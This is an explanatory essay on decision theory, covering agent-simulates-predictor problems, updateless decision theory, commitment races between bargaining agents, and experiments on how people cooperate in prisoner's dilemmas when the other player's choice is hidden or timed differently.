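If Ben finds that Ann's program predicts cooperation, he gets 3 by defecting instead of 2. If he finds that it predicts defection, he gets 1 by defecting instead of 0. He defects either way. Ann's program can predict this without following his long calculation, because a short argument shows that anyone who works out its prediction and then takes the higher payoff will defect. So Ann defects and both get 1. If Ben had been unable to work out the prediction, he might have cooperated on the grounds that it would probably match his choice. Ann would then have predicted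 his cooperation, and he would have got 2.

Decision theorists call this problem "agent simulates predictor". The forum post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* quotes Gary Drescher's statement of it for Newcomb's problem and credits a formal model to Vladimir Slepnev. The post compares two versions. In both, the player and the predictor search for proofs about each other. The player looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

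In one version, the predictor uses Peano arithmetic and has unlimited time, while the player uses the stronger axioms of set theory but considers only proofs up to a certain length. Set theory can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, which lets the player prove that the predictor will forecast one box if and only if the player takes one box. The player finds a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, takes one box, and gets the money.

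In the other version, the player has unlimited time but only the axioms of arithmetic, while the predictor has set theory and the limit on proof length. The predictor again has the stronger logic, but its search is short enough for the player to follow and confirm. The player proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 if the predictor fills the box and $1,000 if it doesn't, and takes both in either case. Set theory has a short proof that the player will take both, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

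More computing power hurts the player here because the player treats the prediction it has worked out as fixed. A comment on the post points out that the second player cannot prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so taking both boxes may be right given what the player can prove, although it still gets $1,000.

Updateless decision theory has a remedy if Ben treats his own calculations like any other observation. He chooses his policy before working out Ann's prediction and keeps to it whatever he finds. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* applies this idea to agents that use logical induction. Early in its computation, such an agent has not worked out the prediction, so it can still believe that the prediction varies with its policy. The post calls this method "just a dirty trick" because the method gives no insight into why the policy is right.

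To use the method, Ben must also decide when to stop thinking and pick the policy. After a second he may not understand the game well enough to choose sensibly, but after an hour he knows Ann's prediction and has lost the advantage of not knowing it. The best moment is somewhere in between, but the general instruction to choose a policy early is too vague to identify it.

### Trying to be the one whom the other predicts

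Predicting well can also put the predictor at a disadvantage. In another game by Slepnev, which Soares and Fallenstein describe, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars, and otherwise neither receives anything. One player is a person, and the other is an updateless program that can simulate the person completely. The person reasons that the program will predict whatever they write, and so writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1, because any other number would earn it nothing.

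*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the game to a choice between writing 1 and writing 2, where both players get nothing if both write 2. A player who writes 1 is sure to get 1. If the opponent predicts correctly with probability p and then makes the best reply, writing 2 has an expected payoff of 2p, so it is better when p is more than 1/2. Commenters point out that, despite the title, this game is much closer to chicken than to the prisoner's dilemma.

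The same calculation works for chicken. Suppose each player gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if they crash, and if only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. Suppose also that Ann predicts Ben's choice correctly with probability p and makes the best reply to her prediction.

- If Ben goes straight, he gets 3 when she predicts it and 0 when she doesn't, which is worth 3p.
- If he swerves, he gets 1 when she predicts it and 2 when she doesn't, which is worth 2 − p.

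Going straight is better for Ben when p is more than 1/2. If p is 0.9, going straight is worth 2.7 to him and swerving 1.1. He therefore benefits from being easy to predict, as long as Ann adapts to him. If she also goes straight to try to make him adapt to her, both get 0.

Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) describes this as a general danger for agents who choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would have worse consequences, no matter how the threat arose. It also makes threats when it expects the other side to give in. In the game of chicken, for example, the first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins, as long as the other driver knows about it.

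"First" here means earlier in logical time, not by the clock. According to Kokotajlo, each agent learns about the other along its own timeline and gives way to whatever commitments it has learned about so far. If Ben decides without considering Ann, and she learns what he will do before she makes up her mind, he is earlier in logical time and might win even if he throws away his wheel an hour after she does.

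The race continues even when agents can become updateless. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, which gives an agent a reason to do it as soon as possible. But an agent that commits early knows less and has thought less. In one of his examples, two machines each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but their standards of fairness differ slightly. When they meet, each regards the other's demand as bullying, and they fight.

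A race to commit first can also spoil cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In one program equilibrium, Ann always cooperates and Ben cooperates 60 percent of the time, which gives him 2.4 and her 1.2. Suppose Ben commits to this arrangement, and to defecting if Ann refuses it. If she learns of this before she commits, she does best to accept. But if she has already made the mirror-image commitment without knowing about his, each requires the other to always cooperate. Neither does, so both defect and get 1, whereas two players who copied each other could have had 2 each.

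Kokotajlo considers the objection that intelligent agents would see such disasters coming and make better commitments. He replies that they face pressure to commit before they have done the thinking that would make them wise. Another objection is that costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people. He answers that reputation restrains people and that they find it hard to bind themselves, whereas a machine could do so by changing its code. He isn't certain that the problem is large.

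A forum post from April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence), is more optimistic. It argues that all participants know the advantage of committing themselves before they read anyone else's commitment, which risks a collision but protects them from threats. The post also denies that simple, stubborn agents would have much power. In the game of chicken, a car with a rock on its accelerator beats any driver who wants to live, but either nobody intelligent put the rock there, or the other drivers can deal directly with whoever did. The post adds that real bargainers have more options than going straight or swerving.

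Refusing to read the other side's commitment removes the reward for making threats, but the two commitments may still be incompatible. In Slepnev's number game, two players who ignore each other get 5 each if both think an equal split is fair, but nothing if one insists on 6 and the other on 5. More options could help if players commit to responses that depend on the other's demand, but those responses must also be compatible.

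The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, published an agenda in April 2026 on "safe Pareto improvements", which links to Kokotajlo's post. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way players bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however the original bargaining would have gone. In chicken, the drivers might use cars that can survive a crash while choosing as they would have otherwise, so that a crash would harm them less. But safer cars make going straight more attractive, so the drivers need some assurance that the change will not alter their choices. The change also does not determine which driver should swerve.

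### What the disagreements turn on

When Ben can't see Ann's choice, the positions disagree mainly about whether he should hold it fixed. A causal reasoner does, because Ben can't influence it. The others let it vary with his own choice, but they disagree about whether the connection between the two choices has to be logical or can be merely evidential.

Once Ben has seen that Ann cooperated, it also matters whether he is choosing an act or a policy. The two questions have four possible combinations of answers. In the table, Ann and Ben reason alike when neither sees the other's choice, and q is 0.9 when Ben sees Ann's.

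| | Ben chooses an act, given what he has seen | Ben chooses a policy |
|---|---|---|
| He holds fixed whatever he cannot cause | Defects in both cases | Defects when he cannot see her choice; copies her when he can, if his policy could have influenced her prediction |
| He lets her choice vary with his | Cooperates when he cannot see her choice; defects when he can | Cooperates in both cases |

Soares and Fallenstein discuss an agent that uses causal reasoning to choose policies. The agent refuses ordinary blackmail but pays a blackmailer who relies on an older copy of its code. Choosing policies therefore doesn't settle the dispute about what to hold fixed.

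If Ann and Ben each try to be the one the other predicts, they could agree on both questions and still crash. Each would choose a policy as if they hadn't yet learned about the other, and would have a reason to go straight if the other were going to adapt. To avoid a crash, they need either something that determines which of them adapts or compatible standards for sharing the gains. Updateless decision theory has each player choose from an earlier point of view, but it doesn't determine whose point of view comes first.

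## What people do when told the other has already decided

None of the main theories gives any weight to when Ann answers if Ben cannot see her answer, but people might. Psychologists and economists have tested this by telling players who chooses first while keeping the choices hidden. They have also compared hidden choices with visible ones. How often people cooperate clearly depends on whether they can see the other player's choice, but the evidence on the effect of timing alone is thinner and partly contradictory.

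### Known and unknown choices

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, compared how often people cooperated in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma under three conditions.

| What participants knew about the other player | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing | 37% |

If the participants who weren't told the other player's choice had imagined each possibility in turn and responded as people do when they know it is true, between 3 and 16 percent of them would have cooperated. The exact figure would have depended on how likely they thought each possibility was, and would have been 9.5 percent if they had thought the two equally likely. The share who actually cooperated, 37 percent, is well above this range.

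The result seems to violate the sure-thing principle, which Leonard Savage made an axiom of rational choice in 1954. If someone prefers one option when they know that an event occurred, and also when they know that it did not, they should prefer that option when they don't know whether the event occurred, according to *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*. Ben's friend who looked in the drawer relied on the same idea.

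That paper suggests that people violate the principle because they want a clear reason for their choice. If Ben knows that Ann cooperated, his reason to defect is to get 3 rather than 2. If he knows that she defected, his reason is to avoid getting 0. When he doesn't know, he can't tell which reason applies, and he may not think far enough to notice that both favour defecting.

Shafir and Tversky also describe what they call quasi-magical thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence an outcome without really believing that it can. Ben would say that his answer can't change Ann's, but he still cooperates, as though this made her more likely to have cooperated. Once he has read her answer, he has nothing left to influence, so he defects.

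An evidential reasoner would show the same pattern for a different reason. They would cooperate while Ann's choice is hidden, if it is likely enough to match their own, and defect once they can see it. The choices alone therefore don't show whether participants made a mistake or treated their own choice as evidence of Ann's.

The 37 percent is also specific to one experiment. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016), the cooperation rate rose from 23 to 60 percent as the payoff for mutual cooperation increased across four otherwise identical games. Comparing conditions within one experiment is therefore much more informative than comparing different experiments.

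### Deciding before or after the other player

People sometimes believe they can influence things they can't, like a gambler who throws the dice gently to get a low number. Psychologists call this the illusion of control. If it explains cooperation, it should matter when the other player chooses, because people who think they can affect a future choice may not think they can affect one already made. Ben would then be more likely to cooperate if Ann were going to write her answer on Wednesday than if she had written it on Monday.

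Morris, Sim and Girotto (1998), in *Distinguishing Sources of Cooperation in the One-Round Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied when the other player decided, without revealing the decision. People cooperated more when the other player had not yet decided. This result fits the illusion of control and is hard to explain with any theory in which timing has no effect of its own.

A later study, *Causality in Solving Economic Problems* (Robinson, Sloman and colleagues, 2010), failed to reproduce the effect. It varied the timing separately from the explanation of why the two choices tended to match. The researchers recruited 116 undergraduates and excluded five for giving joke answers or ignoring the instructions. Each student considered six hypothetical business problems. In one, the student worked for the Bank of Japan and had to buy either dollars or euros while a competitor faced the same choice.

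| Student's profit | Competitor buys dollars | Competitor buys euros |
|---|---|---|
| Student buys dollars | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Student buys euros | $1.2 billion | $100 million |

Buying euros is the dominant option. But in every problem, the competitor's choice had matched the student's 90 percent of the time in the past. If the student takes this as the probability of a match, buying dollars has an expected value of $905 million and buying euros $210 million. An evidential reasoner would buy dollars whenever that probability is above about 56 percent.

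Each student saw six problems: two with a direct-cause explanation, two with a common-cause explanation, and two with no explanation. In the direct-cause problems, the competitor waited to see the student's choice and based their own on it. In the common-cause problems, both sides decided independently using the same economic data.

| Explanation for the matching choices | Chose the dominant option | Cooperated |
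|---|---|---|
| The competitor sees the student's choice and responds | 51% | 49% |
| Both respond to the same data | 64% | 36% |
| None | 66% | 34% |

The explanation had a statistically significant effect, but timing did not. Robinson and colleagues told one group of students that the competitor would decide at the same time as they did, and the other group that the competitor would decide afterwards. They left the direct-cause problems out of this comparison because a competitor who responds to a choice has to move after it. They suggest that the students ignored the timing because other problems stated the causal structure explicitly, so the students expected to be told about any influence.

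No student in this experiment was told that the competitor had already decided, so the results don't show whether Ben would be more likely to defect if he learned that Ann wrote her answer on Monday. They concern only whether people act as if they can influence a choice the other person hasn't made yet.

The direct-cause condition also isn't an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, because the competitor sees the student's choice. If the competitor then matches it 90 percent of the time, causal and evidential reasoners both cooperate. About half the students chose the dominant option anyway. They may have doubted that the competitor would keep matching them, or they may simply have looked for the row with the higher numbers.

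Robinson and colleagues also asked the students to explain their choices in writing. In the two problems without a stated explanation, 94 and 82 percent of students whose reasons implied a common cause chose the dominant option, compared with 12 and 4 percent of those whose reasons implied a direct influence. This difference is much bigger than the one the instructions produced, but the students wrote their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made on other grounds.

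A second experiment partly avoided this problem by having some students think aloud while they chose. It gave 109 students a single scenario about wine prices, with no information about timing, and they rated their willingness to defect from 0 to 100. Among those who worked silently, the average was 59.7 when the competitor followed their price and 78.7 when both prices depended on the quality of the wine. Among those who thought aloud, the averages were 36.4 and 42.4, not a significant difference. Thinking aloud had a larger effect than the causal explanation, lowering the average from 68.6 to 45.3.

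### Live and delayed play

*No effects of synchronicity in online social dilemma experiments* (Evans, Kogler and Sleegers, 2021) could be read as a large test of timing in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers recruited 1,238 people online and paid them according to their choices. The payoffs were 300, 200, 100 and 0 points, Ann and Ben's payoffs multiplied by 100. The study was a registered report, so the researchers submitted their hypotheses and methods for review before collecting data.

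They compared three arrangements:

- They matched participants with partners after everyone had chosen, and revealed the results a week later.
- They matched participants before they chose, and revealed the results a week later.
- They matched participants before they chose, and revealed the results as soon as both had chosen and answered some questions.

Neither early matching nor immediate results had a significant effect on cooperation. The estimate for early matching and its standard error imply a 95 percent interval from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 3, so early matching is unlikely to increase cooperation by much.

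This experiment tested whether already having a particular partner when they decide makes people more cooperative, and whether having to wait for the result makes them less so. It did not vary the order of decisions. In Ann and Ben's terms, the guard pairs them either before or after they write, and reads out the answers either at once or a week later, but he doesn't tell Ben that Ann has already written hers.

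### Hidden moves in other games

The best-known explanation for an effect of move order comes from games in which players need to coordinate. The economist Colin Camerer proposed that knowing someone has moved first is psychologically similar to having seen what they did, which he and his colleagues call virtual observability. In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, the second player acts as if they had seen the first player choose the place the first player likes best, and the first player expects this.

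In *Timing and Virtual Observability in Ultimatum Bargaining and "Weak Link" Coordination Games*, Weber, Camerer and Knez (2004) looked for the effect in two other games. In the weak-link game, each of three players chooses a number from 1 to 7. They all do best if everyone chooses 7, but a player who chooses 7 loses out if anyone else chooses a low number. All three rank the equilibria in the same order, so an effect of timing could not come from players settling on an outcome that only the first mover prefers. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Unobserved timing had a small effect on behaviour in both games.

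The weak-link result may come from repeated play among the same players rather than from hidden moves. Li (2007), in *Are there timing effects in coordination game experiments?*, points out that Weber and colleagues kept groups together for several rounds and revealed their choices after each one, so a first mover could choose a high number in one round to encourage the others in the next. Li repeated the experiment in Shanghai with fixed groups and also found that players who moved in sequence chose numbers about one level higher. When Li mixed the players between rounds, their average choice started at 3.3 and fell to about 1.2.

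Only nine people took part in the mixed version, and Li did not run a simultaneous version with mixed groups. Two other tests are more informative. In one, Li kept the groups fixed and labelled the players first, second and last, but had them choose at the same time. The effect was as large as before, so the labels were enough to produce it. In the other, 42 people played a simpler coordination game with a new partner each round. They made the safe, less profitable choice 79 percent of the time when they moved in sequence and 77 percent when they moved at the same time.

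Neither game resembles the prisoner's dilemma closely, because both have several equilibria. In *Virtual Observability in Sequential Play*, Capra, Holt and Lin (2025) studied two games that each have only one equilibrium. In their version of the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim between 4 and 8 units in steps of 0.5. If the claims are equal, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player with the lower claim receives that claim plus 1 unit, and the other player receives the lower claim minus 1 unit. Each player gains by claiming slightly less than the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim 4.

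A first player who treats their hidden claim as visible would expect the second player to undercut it by 0.5. Claiming 8 would then bring 7.5 − 1 = 6.5, more than any other claim, so the first player should claim 8. Capra and colleagues found the opposite tendency among 108 participants, who each played every version of the games once.

| | Average claim | Share who claimed 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First player | 5.57 | 37% |
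| Both choose at once | 5.94 | 26% |
| Second player | 6.14 | 15% |

First players claimed significantly less than second players. They also claimed 0.27 less than they did when both players chose at once, but this difference is significant only on a one-sided test. The claims of second players, who knew the other player had already made a claim, did not differ significantly from their own claims in simultaneous play. Capra and colleagues suggest that moving first makes people think harder about the game, rather than making them feel observed.

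In the other game, an investor and a trustee each decided how much to give the other. The investor gave 1.94 units on average when moving first and 1.98 when moving second, and the trustee's returns did not depend on the order either. Weber and colleagues had likewise found that proposers in the ultimatum game offered nearly the same amounts whatever the order, a result they attributed to people's concern for fairness.

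Capra and colleagues also report that Güth and colleagues (1998) found no effect of order in games that players can solve by removing dominated options. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma is such a game. Even if Ann felt that Ben could see her answer, backward induction would lead her to defect. Virtual observability therefore can't explain why people cooperate in this game when they move first. They would have to expect the second player to copy them rather than do what pays best. Players in Daley and Sadowski's (2017) model of magical thinking act as if their opponents copy choices that those opponents cannot see. In Ann and Ben's game, a player who gave such copying a probability above 1/2 would cooperate.

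### Four explanations for cooperation

These experiments bear on four possible reasons why people cooperate. Each would lead Ben to respond differently to what he learns about Ann.

| Why Ben might cooperate | Ann chose earlier, unseen | Ann will choose later, without seeing his choice | He sees that she cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Weaker reason | Stronger reason | No reason |
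| Evidence from his own choice | Depends on how well their choices match | The same | No reason |
| Moral obligation to return cooperation | Depends on what he expects her to have done | Depends on what he expects her to do | Strongest reason |
| Timing as a cue for coordination | No reason, since the game has one equilibrium | No reason | No reason |

Moral obligation cannot explain all of Shafir and Tversky's result. More people cooperated when they knew the other player had cooperated than when they knew the other player had defected, so some may have felt they should return the favour. But even more cooperated when they didn't know what the other player had chosen, and so knew of no favour to return. A general duty to cooperate doesn't explain this either, because it would apply just as much when the other player's choice is known.

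*Reciprocity, Trust, and the Sense of Control* proposes that many people treat the prisoner's dilemma as an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. They then cooperate if they expect the other player to, whether that expectation comes from trusting people in general or from feeling some control over what the other player does. This may describe some participants, but 84 percent of those who knew that the other player had cooperated still defected.

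In *Social Preferences and Cooperation in Simple Social Dilemma Games*, Cox, Karam and Murphy removed the other person to test the role of concern for others. Cooperation was only slightly lower without a human counterpart, and the difference was not significant. This is evidence against moral obligation as the main cause of cooperation. It also casts doubt on the idea that most cooperators were relying on the symmetry argument, unless they expected whatever replaced the other person to reason as they did.

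Changing the explanation for the 90 percent match rate changed the cooperation rate among Robinson and colleagues' students by 13 percentage points. The explanation should have made no difference if the students treated their own choice purely as evidence. Perhaps some used the match rate as evidence while others asked whether they could influence the competitor. Those who cooperated because the competitor would see their choice were right to think they could influence the competitor, since the problem said that the competitor would respond to it.

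With strangers, one's own choice may also be too weak as evidence to justify cooperating. Suppose Ben thinks the share of people who cooperate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If he treats himself as a first random example, he should expect a stranger to cooperate with probability 2/3 if he cooperates and 1/3 if he defects. The difference is 1/3, but with his payoffs it would have to be more than 1/2 for cooperating to be worthwhile. The evidence is even weaker if he already has a good idea of the share, and Charness and colleagues found that participants' estimates closely tracked the actual cooperation rates.

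### Why behaviour does not show which choice is rational

People regularly break rules that almost everyone accepts on reflection, including those of logic and probability. Stanovich and West (1999) examine why accounts of how people reason sometimes differ from accounts of how they should. If 37 percent of people cooperate when they don't know the other player's choice, either they or the 63 percent who defect could be making a mistake. A causal reasoner and an evidential reasoner can agree about every result in these experiments and still disagree about which group is right.

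Another difficulty is that experimenters control how much money or how many points participants get, but not how much they care about the other player or about fairness. Anyone who would feel guilty enough about defecting to prefer cooperating isn't in a prisoner's dilemma, so their cooperation is no evidence of how to choose in one.

Experimenters also can't settle the question by checking who earns more. When they match strangers arbitrarily, a player's partner is equally likely to cooperate whichever choice the player makes. In the game that Evans and colleagues used, defectors can therefore expect to earn 100 points more than cooperators. An evidential reasoner who knew this would defect too, so the theories don't disagree about such games. If experimenters could find pairs who nearly always chose alike, cooperators would earn more, but the two sides already disagree about whether earning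 more is a sign of rationality.
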